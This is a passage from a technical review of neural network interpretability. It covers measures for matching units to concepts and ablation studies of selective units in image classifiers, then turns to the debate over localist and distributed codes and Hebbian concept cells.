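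Dividing r by f gives one such number, the factor by which a response should multiply the odds that the image belongs to the class, whatever the mixture of images. For unit 1199, any activation above zero multiplies the odds of a Monarch by about 5.5. An activation high enough to reach the top 60 multiplies them by roughly 34,000, though this figure rests on a single false alarm. A strong response is therefore close to proof of a Monarch and a weaker one is only a hint, but 95 per cent of Monarchs don't produce a strong response.

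### Tests of the measures themselves

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures of how well a concept describes a unit. They reasoned that a good measure should give a lower score when the concept becomes too narrow or too broad. To make a concept too narrow, they removed half of its labels at random, as if someone had described a unit that responds to all cats as responding only to black cats. To make it too broad, they added the label to random images until it was twice as common. The tests covered vision models, language models and idealised units, and a measure passed if its score fell for more than 90 per cent of units in every version.

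Only five measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the overlap score and the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision over the most activating images failed completely when the concept was too broad, because labelling more images with the concept never lowers it. If a unit responds only to pets, all its top images also show animals, so "animal" gets the same perfect score as "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues call this measure "recall" because they treat the concept as a prediction of the unit's activity.

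The difference in means, the covariance rule's score, failed when the concept was too narrow. It fell noticeably for only 60 per cent of units, and AUC for only 53 per cent. Another measure, of which informedness is a rescaled version, also failed, at 64 per cent. These measures failed because the concept is rare. When half the labels are missing, the unit responds to as many images outside the class as inside it, but these false alarms are a tiny share of all images outside the class.

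If a unit has an activation of 1 for every image in a class and for an equal number of other images, and 0 for the rest, half of its responses are false alarms. A perfect unit would score 1 on every measure in the table.

| Measure | Class is 1 in 4 images | Class is 1 in 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.67 | 0.999 |
| CCMAS | 0.50 | 0.998 |
| Informedness | 0.67 | 0.999 |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.9995 |
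| Correlation | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Overlap | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the class is rare, the covariance rule gives this unit almost the same score as a perfect one, whereas correlation separates the two. The covariance rule is therefore much safer to use on a balanced set of dogs and cats than on one ImageNet class against the other 999. The result is also a reason not to report informedness, the measure Gale and colleagues favoured, without precision.

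Oikarinen and colleagues ran a second comparison on units whose function they already knew, most of them output units, and checked whether each measure scored the correct concept above the incorrect ones. They warn that hidden units may differ from output units. Correlation did best, with an average score of 0.88 out of 1, against 0.81 for F1 and the overlap score, 0.70 for the difference in means and 0.67 for precision over the top images. Cosine similarity scored 0.87, but adding 1 to every activation ruined its performance in one network. Cosine similarity is the simple Hebbian rule's score divided by each unit's overall scale, so it also favors units that are always active.

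Newer work has adopted some of these lessons. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) scores a unit's label on three measures: the unit's mean activation on generated pictures of the label, the AUC for separating those pictures from random images, and the correlation between the unit's activations on real images and another model's estimate of how well each image fits the label. It includes the AUC because a unit with a high mean may also respond strongly to many other things. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) points out that comparing a unit's label with the correct answer works only in the final layer, where the correct answer is known. It uses a mean activation rate for earlier layers of a ResNet-50 and a transformer. The name suggests that this is the share of matching images that activate the unit, in which case it doesn't count non-matching images that also activate it.

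Other researchers still rely on the top images. Dravid and colleagues judged each unit's top 20 images, but also ran a prediction task on held-out images and checked whether the number of images mattered. As Oikarinen and colleagues explain, researchers use top images largely to reduce labelling, since someone has to label only the images that activate the unit most. But every photograph in Dogs-vs-Cats and ImageNet already has a class label, so a researcher can calculate correlation, F1, recall and precision for all 28,224 units from the same activations that produced the Hebbian ranking.

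## Does the network need its most selective units?

A unit can have a high association score even if the network doesn't use it. If every connection from unit C to the next layer had a weight of zero, C's association score would stay the same, but its response couldn't affect the network's answer. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) makes the same point about probes, using a simple network built so that the information a probe finds in it plays no causal role. To test whether a network depends on a unit, researchers use ablation, which means silencing the unit and measuring how much worse the network performs.

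Removing a selective unit usually has almost no effect on overall accuracy, but it can sharply reduce accuracy on a few classes.

### How to ablate a unit

A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Measure the trained network's accuracy on each class, using images from outside the training set.
2. Replace every value in the unit's activation map with a constant, usually zero, and leave the rest of the network alone.
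3. Measure the accuracy on each class again.
4. Repeat with other units for comparison.

Let Δₖ be the fall in accuracy on class k. If all K classes have the same number of images, the fall in overall accuracy is the average of these:

$$\Delta_{\text{overall}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k$$

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so if removing a unit made the network misclassify every Monarch butterfly and changed nothing else, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. A researcher who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the network does not need the unit.

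Removing any unit may do some harm, so researchers compare the effect of removing selective units with that of removing random units from the same layer. Units with similar average activity make a stricter comparison, since silencing a very active unit changes the next layer's input more. Researchers also remove units in groups, in case several have the same function.

### Zero or the mean

The choice of constant can change the result. In ResNet50's last convolutional layer, we can calculate the effect exactly, because the output for each class is a weighted sum of the averaged channels. Let g be the weight from a unit to the output for a class, and let m₁, m₀, ū and p have the same meanings as before. On images of the class, silencing the unit lowers that output, on average, by

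$$\text{set to zero: } g\,m_1\qquad\qquad \text{set to the mean: } g\,(m_1-\bar u)=(1-p)\,g\,(m_1-m_0)$$

The first expression is the scaled simple Hebbian score times g, the strength of the unit's connection to the output. The second is proportional to g times the covariance rule's score. An association score therefore includes part of what ablation measures, but not g. Units in earlier layers have no such simple formula because their effects pass through many further steps.

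Unit A has a mean of 8.5 on both dogs and cats. Setting it to zero lowers the "dog" output by about 8.5g on every photograph. This can cause errors even though A carries no information, because training adjusted the other weights with that constant present. Setting A to its mean changes almost nothing. By contrast, unit D is already at zero on seven of the eight photographs, so setting it to zero changes only one of them, while setting it to its mean, 2.5, gives it a value it never takes on any photograph.

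Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the two methods on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means, which suggests that most units in those networks behave more like D than like A. They used zeros in their other experiments, and most later studies of image classifiers have done the same.

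### Overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues investigated whether selective units are more important than others. They tested a small fully connected network on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet. For each unit, they calculated CCMAS for the class with the highest mean activation. They silenced the unit and recorded how much the network's error on test images increased.

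A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much damage removing it caused. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network, it was −0.428, so removing a selective unit tended to do less harm than removing an unselective one. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers. The later layers, where selective units are more common, showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units was no more harmful than removing others.

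Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalisation, a training method that keeps each unit's activations to a standard mean and spread, made units less selective and networks more robust to ablation. They suggested that highly selective units might be harmful, and that studying them to understand a network might be misleading. But batch normalisation changes many other things about training, so this is only suggestive evidence of a link between selectivity and robustness.

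The ablation results are averages over all classes, so ablating a selective unit should change them less than ablating a unit that responds to many classes, even if the network depends heavily on the selective unit for its own class.

### Accuracy on particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the test in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measuring accuracy separately for each class. They used AlexNet and ResNet18, each trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Unit 115 in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 per cent and on bedrooms by 15 per cent. If these are percentage points, the two scenes together account for about 0.1 points of the 0.2-point overall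 fall. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 per cent.

More than half of the units in that layer caused a fall of over 10 per cent in at least one class. With 365 classes, a unit's worst result would look bad even if its effects were scattered at random, so Zhou and colleagues ran a control in which they silenced random directions instead of single units. They mixed the layer's activations with a random rotation, set one of the mixed values to zero and rotated back. Single units did more damage to their worst-hit class than random directions did, so picking the worst class doesn't fully explain the damage.

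Zhou and colleagues' results also agree with those of Morcos and colleagues. Removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less but reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more. To see whether selectivity could predict which class would lose the most accuracy, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the units of three networks and tested it on two others. It correctly predicted the worst-hit scene for 38 per cent of units, compared with about 0.3 per cent for random guessing. The correlation between a unit's activation and the network's predicted probability for each class did equally well. That measure is close to the correlation score for ranking units, so this is some evidence that association identifies the classes a unit matters to, although it was wrong for about six units in ten.

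Removing groups of units had larger effects. Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Averaged over all the scenes, removing five units lowered accuracy on the chosen class by about 28 per cent, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40 per cent. Removing random units made a negligible difference.

Bau and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the VGG16 scene classifier that contains the airplane unit. They ranked the 512 units of its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on ski resorts. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the snow unit alone lowered accuracy by 9 to 10 per cent, according to *Neuron Interpretation*, a set of course notes by Feucht and Bau (2024). The table gives the results of removing groups of units. Accuracy on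 ski resorts is balanced accuracy, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Units removed | Ski resorts (%) | All 365 scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| 4 most important | 64.0 | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 492 least important | 77.7 | 2.1 |

The bottom row is a control. Removing 492 units disturbs the network far more than removing 20, yet it harmed recognition of ski resorts much less. The 20 units therefore matter for what they contribute, and not only because the network had never run without them. Bau and colleagues also ranked the units on training images and measured the damage on separate ones, which avoids picking units whose removal caused errors by chance. The pattern held for other scenes. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important units lowered its accuracy to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 lowered it by 3.6 per cent.

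The 20 units aren't specific to ski resorts, however. Ski resorts are one scene in 365, so missing all of them would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. It fell by 0.7 points, so more than half of the loss came from other scenes. This fits what the units respond to, since snow and mountains appear in many scenes. Bau and colleagues found that units important to many scenes were easier to interpret than units important to only one or none.

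In both experiments, the researchers picked the units whose removal did the most damage and then looked at what those units responded to, rather than starting from the most selective units. They showed that a class can depend on a small group of units, but a search that starts from a Hebbian ranking might find a different group.

### Fourteen units for "cat"

In a more recent study, *Localization and Generative Control of Concept-Specific Neurons in Deep Neural Networks*, Verbytskyi and Haidaienko (December 2025) report an even stronger effect for cats. They searched four convolutional layers of VGG16 for the smallest set of units that could recognise a class on its own. They set every unit to zero, then restored units one at a time, always choosing the one that most increased the network's confidence in the class, until confidence reached 0.8. They needed 14 units for "cat" and 17 for "dog".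 Removing these sets from the intact network reduced accuracy by 76.2 per cent on cats and 69.8 per cent on dogs.

The paper leaves out the controls that would make these numbers informative. It doesn't report accuracy on any other class, so the 14 units might be just as necessary for dogs or foxes. It also doesn't report how much accuracy falls after removing 14 random units. (It does use random sets in another test, where the "cat" units responded to pictures of noise and textures five times as often as the random units did.) In ImageNet's usual numbering, the "cat" class is tabby cats and the "dog" class is Bernese mountain dogs, so the results don't concern cats or dogs in general.

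The researchers also don't make clear what they counted as a neuron. They describe the sets as less than 0.1 per cent of the neurons in the four layers, but those layers have 2,048 channels, and 14 channels would be 0.7 per cent. If a neuron is one position in one channel, there are about 700,000 and the percentage is right. But it would then be surprising if removing 14 positions did so much damage, since each covers only part of the image.

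The search has a weakness if the zeros apply to all four layers at once, as the description implies. The layers come one after another, so the output can't depend on the photograph until each layer has at least one active unit. The first three additions can therefore raise the network's confidence only by the same amount for every photograph. The result fits the finding that a class can depend on a few units, but the experiments by Zhou and Bau are much better evidence for it.

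### Hurting one class and helping others

Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, deleted units one at a time from AlexNet and VGG-19. They concentrated on fc6 and fc7, which have 4,096 units each. They tested the networks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using the five from each class that the networks handled best. Deleting one unit rarely changes a network's answer, so they measured the loss, which also reflects small changes in the network's confidence.

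Deleting units had tiny effects. The median deletion in AlexNet's fc6 increased the loss by 0.053 per cent. As in the work of Morcos and colleagues, the more selective a unit was, the less damage its deletion tended to do. The correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.43 in AlexNet's fc6 and −0.32 in VGG-19's. It was also negative in most convolutional layers, but not in the last one of either network.

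Deleting some selective units reduced the total loss. In AlexNet's fc6, 597 units had this effect, or 29 per cent of the more selective half. Deleting them made the network slightly worse on the unit's preferred class and slightly better on the others. This may be because selective units also respond to images of other classes. The Monarch unit, for example, responds to 17 per cent of them. Removing such a unit would slightly reduce support for the wrong answer on those images.

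Kanda and colleagues chose the 597 units because deleting them lowered the total loss. If the loss on the preferred class rises while the total falls, the loss on the other classes has to fall, so this improvement doesn't show that selective units usually harm other classes. The damage to the preferred class is more informative because it appeared even among units whose removal helped overall.

Kanda and colleagues also deleted many units at once and varied the proportion of selective ones. Networks with both selective and unselective units did better than networks with only one kind. Selective units therefore contribute to overall accuracy, even though removing any one of them has little effect.

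### Redundant units

Suppose a network contains two copies of unit C, and the next layer signals "dog" when their activations add up to more than 1. Removing either unit does no harm, because the other still has an activation of 2 on dogs. Removing both makes the network miss every dog. If the threshold is 3 instead of 1, removing either unit makes the network miss every dog. The units have the same selectivity and association scores in both cases, but removing one of them is harmless only in the first.

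If removing one unit does little damage, that is therefore only weak evidence that the network doesn't use what the unit represents. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a study by Amjad and colleagues in which removing single units gave the same result as in Morcos and colleagues' experiments, but removing more and more units together suggested that selectivity was beneficial. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) attributes some of a network's robustness to several units representing the same feature.

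Redundancy may vary with depth. *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (2019) argues that other filters can replace units in the first few layers, while units in the fully connected layer before the output are highly selective and have few substitutes. This is hard to reconcile with Morcos and colleagues' finding that ablations in early layers did the most damage.

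Training also affects how much a network depends on single units. Dropout silences random units during training, so the network learns to work without them. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing a single unit from that layer reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class much less. However, overall accuracy was 2 per cent lower than without dropout, and the preceding layer became more vulnerable.

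### Training a network to be less selective

Ablation shows what happens when someone removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it. Leavitt and Morcos asked a different question, whether a network has to develop selective units at all. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification error}-\alpha\times\text{mean selectivity}$$

The mean selectivity is the average of the units' CCMAS values, each computed for the unit's strongest class. The average is taken within each layer and then across layers, so that wide layers don't dominate, and it excludes the output layer. When α is negative, selectivity increases the loss, so training reduces selectivity. A positive α has the opposite effect.

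They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting. For ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, setting α to −1 reduced mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty, and it dropped further and further as selectivity fell below 0.10. Reducing selectivity didn't improve accuracy in the other two networks. ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 could lose about 60 per cent of its selectivity with no change in accuracy, and nearly all of it with a loss of about 2 per cent. A network similar to VGG16 lost 0.5 per cent in accuracy when its selectivity fell to a fifth of its original value. Increasing selectivity made all three networks less accurate.

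A network might satisfy the penalty without becoming less informative. If a unit's mean is 3 for one class and 1 for the rest, its CCMAS is 0.5. Adding 4 to every activation lowers this to 0.17, but the unit separates the classes as well as before, and the next layer can subtract the 4. The network could also move selectivity from single units to combinations of them. Leavitt and Morcos checked for both possibilities with a comparison that ignores constants and linear mixing, and found that networks trained with the penalty still differed from ordinary ones. They also searched for the most selective combinations of units and found that these became less selective too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they changed very little. Class selectivity may therefore have persisted in combinations of units in those layers.

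These results are consistent with the damage to ski resorts and youth hostels. A network can learn to classify well with less selective units, but an ordinary network that has learned highly selective units depends on some of them for particular classes. Leavitt and Morcos reported only overall accuracy, so accuracy on some classes may have fallen even where the average improved.

### Do probes and association scores find the units that matter?

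In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared ablation with linear probes in AlexNet, using 50 ImageNet classes, and in VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, using eight. For each class and layer, they measured every unit's selectivity and its average activation over all the images. They defined selectivity as the difference between the unit's mean activation on the class and on other classes, which is also the covariance rule's score.

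They divided the units of each layer into four equal groups by selectivity, then divided each of those into four equal groups by average activation, giving 16 groups per layer. They trained a probe on each group to see how well it could identify the class. They then set the group to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranked list of answers, so a fall from first to fourth counts as three.

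The two tests often gave different results. Probes did well with the groups most selective for the class and with the groups that responded least to it compared with other classes, but removing the latter had no effect on how well the network identified the class. Among the selective groups, removing the most active one did by far the most damage. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, it moved "bookcase" down nearly 300 places in the network's ranking of classes. Few other groups mattered much in AlexNet and VGG16. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, removing the most active group still did the most damage, but removing several others also hurt performance.

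Part of this pattern may come from setting units to zero. A unit that switches off for dogs is already near zero on dog photographs, so setting it to zero barely changes its output. It might stop the network from calling a cat a dog, but Hayne and colleagues measured the damage only on images of the class itself. Setting a very active unit to zero changes its output more. Activity can't fully explain the pattern, though, because zeroing the most active unselective groups did little damage in AlexNet and VGG16. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) also found many units with high activations and low importance.

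Probes have done better in other kinds of network. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) used a probe to rank units by how strongly they represented a variable that the network needed to account for. Removing the top-ranked units changed the network's estimates considerably more than removing random or low-ranked ones. In language models, *H-Probes* (2026) compared removing the directions that a probe had identified with removing an equal number of random directions. Removing the probe's directions reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more, but the results on another benchmark were mixed.

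Hayne and colleagues' results suggest that a Hebbian search should choose units that score highly under both the simple rule and the covariance rule. The group whose removal does the most damage has a large difference between m₁ and m₀ and a large average activation, so its m₁ is large too. The units chosen this way would be the first to ablate, one at a time and then together, with the effects measured on dogs, cats and other classes. The single-unit tests are necessary because a group in a 512-channel layer of VGG16 contains 32 units, and the damage from removing all of them doesn't show that the network needs any particular one.

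## Do the selective units show a localist or a distributed code?

A scene classifier can depend on twenty units to recognise ski resorts even if no single unit stands for ski resorts. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether single units stand for whole categories (a localist code) or categories are represented across many units (a distributed code), first in models of reading and memory and then in the brain. The disagreement matters for the Hebbian search because localist and distributed networks could produce much the same ranked list of units.

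### What each side claims

Page argues that a model of the mind should contain localist units for the things it is about, such as words in a model of word recognition. He objects to "thoroughgoing distributed representation", the view that localist units are unnecessary and undesirable. But he doesn't reject distributed codes, since a word with its own unit at one level can still be a pattern over many units at another. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, make a related case about the brain, where researchers have found single cells that respond to hands, for example.

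Plaut and McClelland defend the opposite view, held by the parallel distributed processing school, that the activity of one unit has no definite meaning until we know what the others are doing. One attraction of this view is that similar things have overlapping patterns of activity, so a network can apply what it has learned about familiar words to a new one. Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, reports their objection that a researcher who claims a cell is localist has to show that it responds to one class of thing and no other.

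Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, accept that the brain may contain cells that respond only to one's grandmother, but doubt that these cells help anyone recognise her. They imagine a machine that measures a customer's weight, blood sugar and so on, then serves pie, salad, noodles or steak. A light on the machine turns red for pie and green for salad. The colour matches the meal, but the machine would serve the same meal with the light unplugged.

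Their main evidence comes from recordings of 219 neurons in a monkey that was sorting pictures into trees and non-trees. A program could identify a picture's category from these recordings with 83 per cent accuracy. Leaving out the 57 neurons that responded to only one category made no significant difference, but the program did much worse without 49 neurons that responded to both categories and preferred one. None of the 57 responded to every picture in its category, which probably explains why they added so little.

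But the researchers removed the selective neurons only from the analysis, and those neurons were still active in the monkey's brain. The result shows that the other neurons carried enough information to replace the selective ones, but not which neurons the monkey used. In an image classifier, researchers can silence the units directly, and such ablations suggest that some selective units matter for particular classes.

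Thomas and French also point out that they know of no patient who has lost the ability to recognise one familiar person and nobody else. Page's account allows for this because many cells could stand for the same face, and losing a few would then do no harm. Thomas and French answer that neighbouring cells tend to respond to similar things, so localised damage should sometimes destroy all the cells for one face.

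### Sparse codes

Thomas and French would rather measure how sparse a code is than call it localist or distributed. A code is sparse if each input activates only a small share of the units. Bowers and colleagues distinguish sparseness from selectivity, which concerns how many different inputs activate a given unit.

How sparse a code is does not determine whether it is localist. Suppose a layer has 500 units and each responds to 20 of 1,000 image classes. That makes 10,000 pairings of a unit with a class, or an average of 10 units per class. Only about 2 per cent of the layer responds to any one image, so the code is very sparse, but no unit's response identifies a single class. If there were instead only 5 classes, each with 100 units of its own, every unit would be localist even though the code would be much less sparse, with a fifth of the layer responding to every image.

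Thomas and French's index instead measures the share of images that a single neuron responds to. A low value doesn't make a neuron localist either. Unit D from the Hebbian example responds to only one photograph in eight, but it misses three of the four dogs.

### What each view predicts for the ranked list

If a network has a localist code for dogs, its list for "dog" should begin with a unit, or several copies of one, that responds more to every dog than to anything else. Bowers and colleagues measure this with a margin:

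$$S=\min_{\text{members}}u\;-\;\max_{\text{non-members}}u$$

A unit's margin is its weakest response to a member of the category minus its strongest response to a non-member. The margin is positive only if the unit passes the strict localist test. For the four invented units, it is 2 for B and C, 0 for D and −1 for A. If the code is distributed, we would expect the association scores to decline smoothly down the list and no unit to have a positive margin, because every unit's activations for dogs would overlap with those for other images.

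The shape of the list is weaker evidence than the margin, because localist units can respond partly to things that resemble their own category. Page gives the example of a cell for his great-aunt, which would respond fairly strongly to a picture of his grandmother, who looked similar, but not to a picture of the wrestler Giant Haystacks. Similarly, a network with separate units for dogs, wolves and foxes could show a smooth decline below its dog unit. A gap at the top isn't conclusive either, since some unit has to come first and its lead may only reflect the scale of its activations.

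Page uses the great-aunt argument against Abbott, Rolls and Tovee's study of 14 neurons in monkeys. They found that the number of faces they could tell apart grew exponentially with the number of neurons they used, and concluded that the code was distributed. Page replies that localist cells would give the same result, because a cell's partial responses carry information about faces other than its own. He supports this with a simulation of a localist network. If he is right, a linear probe that identifies dogs accurately from hundreds of units is not evidence against a localist code.

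A merely selective unit is consistent with both a localist and a distributed code. AlexNet's Monarch unit, for example, responds to most Monarchs but also to some other images. In a distributed code, the unit can contribute to many patterns but contribute more to the pattern for Monarchs than to most others. In a localist code, it might stand for something else that most Monarch photographs contain, such as orange wings. The unit's jitterplot for Monarchs could look the same in both cases.

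The margin also has a weakness, because it depends on only two images: the member that activates the unit least and the non-member that activates it most. Adding images can therefore lower the margin but never raise it. Bowers and colleagues tested their networks on artificial words, in which every K is identical, whereas a photograph labelled "dog" might show only a tail behind a sofa. One such photograph is enough to disqualify a dog unit.

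### Units for parts

Aguilar-Canto and Calvo concluded that their top-ranked units encode aspects of dogs and cats. If one of these units responds to snouts, that is evidence against calling it a localist unit for dogs, because foxes have snouts too, but it could still be a localist unit for snouts.

Roy illustrates the distinction with McClelland and Rumelhart's model of reading, which has units for letter features, letters and words. The unit for T responds to every word that contains a T, and each word activates several letter units. The letter layer is therefore a distributed code for words but a localist code for letters.

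A unit that fails the test for dogs may stand for some other category, such as snouts, or for none. A researcher could check for snout units by repeating the Hebbian search with new labels, setting v to 1 whenever a snout is visible, whatever the animal. A unit with a positive margin on these labels would be localist for snouts.

This risks making the localist view impossible to refute. Spratling and Johnson (2004) point out in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition* that we could turn any distributed code into a local one by inventing words for whatever its units prefer. They argue that "local" and "distributed" describe how a network responds to a particular stimulus, so the same network can use both kinds of code. For example, a network with one unit per letter gives a local code for "a" and a distributed code for "ab".

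Roy requires only that a unit have a meaning on its own, so he counts retinal cells that respond to edges as localist. That standard is easy to meet and arguably removes most of the disagreement between the localist and distributed views. A search for localist units is a stricter test if the researcher names the category before looking at the units.

### Networks that have to remember several words

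Distributed codes have a problem when a network must keep several items active at once. The table shows two invented four-unit codes for four animals.

| | Distributed code | Localist code |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| Cat | 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 |
| Fox | 1 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 0 |
| Wolf | 0 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 1 |
| Dog and cat together | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 0 |
| Fox and wolf together | 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 |

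In the distributed code, a dog with a cat produces the same pattern as a fox with a wolf, so the two pairs can't be told apart from the pattern alone. Researchers call this the superposition catastrophe. (It is different from the superposition hypothesis, which is the idea that networks store more features than they have units.) The localist code avoids the ambiguity because each animal has its own unit.

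In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) proposed that this is why some cells in the cortex are so selective. They trained a recurrent network, in which hidden units feed back into one another, to keep several words active at once. The network learned highly selective units for letters and words, and many of these units were localist.

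The 2015 study examined when this happens. It used 1,000 possible artificial words, each combining one of 10 opening consonants, one of 10 vowels and one of 10 final consonants. A network with 200 hidden units learned either 30 or 300 of them. In one condition it recalled lists of up to nine words in order, and in the other it saw one word at a time. The last column below counts hidden units with a margin above 0.5 for at least one letter, on a scale where activations run from 0 to 1.

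| Training | Recall of new words | Localist letter units |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words, one at a time | 81 per cent | 0 |
| 300 words, one at a time | 100 per cent | 0 |
| 30 words, in lists | almost none | 0 |
| 300 words, in lists | nearly as good as for familiar words | 14 |

Bowers and colleagues suggest that the network trained on lists of 30 words failed on new words because it resolved ambiguous patterns in favour of familiar ones. With 300 words, too many familiar combinations fitted each pattern for this to work. The network instead learned separate letter units, which also allowed it to recall new words. This challenges the assumption that networks of this type need distributed codes to generalise.

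The researchers then removed selective units one at a time. Removing a unit that switched on for a particular letter made the network fail on an average of 25 per cent of the words with that letter and almost none of the others. But even in a network with localist units, the more selective unit can be unnecessary. Two of the units responded to the letter "i". Removing the more selective one, with a margin of 0.99, did no harm, whereas removing the other, with a margin of 0.42, made the network fail on every word with an "i".

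The link between selective units and the superposition catastrophe is uncertain. Martin later found that increasing the potential for ambiguous blends did not increase the number of highly selective units. An ordinary image classifier also has less need to avoid such blends, since it is trained to give only one label per photograph. If a dog and a cat appear side by side, the convolutional layers respond to them at different positions, so their patterns mostly stay separate until the network pools its feature maps.

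### Localist units without a memory task

In their 2018 experiments, Gale and colleagues found localist units in feed-forward networks, which have no feedback connections and handled one input at a time. Each input was a string of 500 ones and zeros. Members of a class shared a block of 50 ones and had random values elsewhere. After the networks learned to sort the strings into ten classes, usually 0 to 10 per cent of the hidden units were localist for a class.

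These units depended on what the class members had in common. As the researchers randomly switched more of the shared 1s to 0s, localist units became rarer, and none remained once about 40 per cent of the block had been switched. The classes were still statistically different at that point, because the block contained nearly twice as many 1s as an equal stretch of the random part. Martin also found that units became less selective when the relation between inputs and classes was less systematic.

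Photographs of dogs share no fixed block of pixels, so any feature they have in common has to emerge from the network's own processing. Gale and colleagues therefore expected localist units in the middle and upper layers of deep networks, but not in the last hidden layer, where one-hot outputs might suppress them. Their later search of AlexNet found no localist units, which counts against the prediction for that network.

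Dropout could make localist units more common. Networks averaged 18 localist units without dropout, 16 when 20 per cent of the hidden units were silenced during training, and 74 when 90 per cent were. Gale and colleagues suggest that localist units offer some protection against this kind of noise. With 20 per cent dropout, a localist unit stays intact four times out of five, whereas a pattern spread over the whole layer loses a fifth of its units every time. Having several copies of a localist unit would make it more likely that at least one stays intact.

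### Could network size explain the contrast?

Size might explain why searches of image classifiers don't find localist units, since the networks that formed them are tiny compared with VGG19. In the 2018 experiments, the number of localist units peaked in hidden layers of 1,000 units, and their share peaked in layers of 500. Gale and colleagues suggest that larger layers have so much spare capacity that they don't need localist units.

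But a small network doesn't always form them. Bowers and colleagues trained a network on 300 words, one at a time, with 10 hidden units instead of 200. Learning took 10 million trials instead of 30,000, but no unit reached a margin of 0.5. A small layer and long training were not enough when the network didn't need to keep several words active at once.

Relative to the number of classes, the image classifiers are smaller than the networks in the 2018 experiments. A 500-unit layer in those experiments had 50 units for each of its ten classes. The last convolutional layer of VGG19 has 512 units for 1,000 classes, so at least 488 classes could not have a unit to themselves. ResNet50's widest layers have 2,048 units, or about two per class. VGG19 may therefore lack localist units because its layers have too few units for the number of classes, rather than too many. Researchers could test this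 by training classifiers of different widths on the same photographs, varying the number of classes, and counting the units with positive margins.

### Concept cells from Hebbian learning

There is also a theoretical argument that Hebbian learning can produce highly selective cells. Calvo Tapia, Tyukin and Makarov (2020), in *Universal principles justify the existence of concept cells*, set out to explain cells that respond to a person both in pictures and as a written or spoken name. Their neurons start with random weights and learn without labels, by a relative of Oja's rule:

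$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\alpha\,y\,(\beta^2 s-v\,w)$$

Here, s is the list of a neuron's inputs, w is the list of its weights, and v is the weighted sum of the inputs. The neuron's response, y, is the amount by which v exceeds a threshold, or zero if it doesn't. The weights change only when the neuron responds to a stimulus. They then move towards the stimulus, at a speed set by the constant α, and settle when w points in the same direction as s and has length β, also a constant.

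The neuron becomes selective because of the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. As Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2018), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain*, explain, two random directions in such a space are almost always close to a right angle. A neuron with weights that match one stimulus therefore receives a weighted sum near zero from the others. If P is the probability that it stays silent for any one other stimulus, and there are L stimuli in all, the probability that it responds to only one is

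$$P^{\,L-1}$$

P rises quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose there are 400 stimuli and a neuron has a 95 per cent chance of continuing to respond to the stimulus it is learning. The formulas then imply that almost no neurons with 10 inputs become selective, while about 54 per cent of those with 20 inputs and 96 per cent of those with 30 do.

A second layer turns these narrow responses into concepts by linking stimuli that arrive close together in time. In a simulation with musical notes, first-layer neurons learned individual sound waves, and second-layer neurons learned to respond to a note regardless of the wave's phase. If β stays the same, the number of inputs a second-layer neuron needs grows with the cube of the number of stimuli it links.

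The argument assumes that the stimuli are random, with positive and negative values equally likely. It also assumes that there are many more neurons than stimuli, that the neurons in a layer don't affect one another, and that β has a suitable value for each layer. The result depends heavily on the timing in the second layer, which effectively provides the information about which stimuli belong together.

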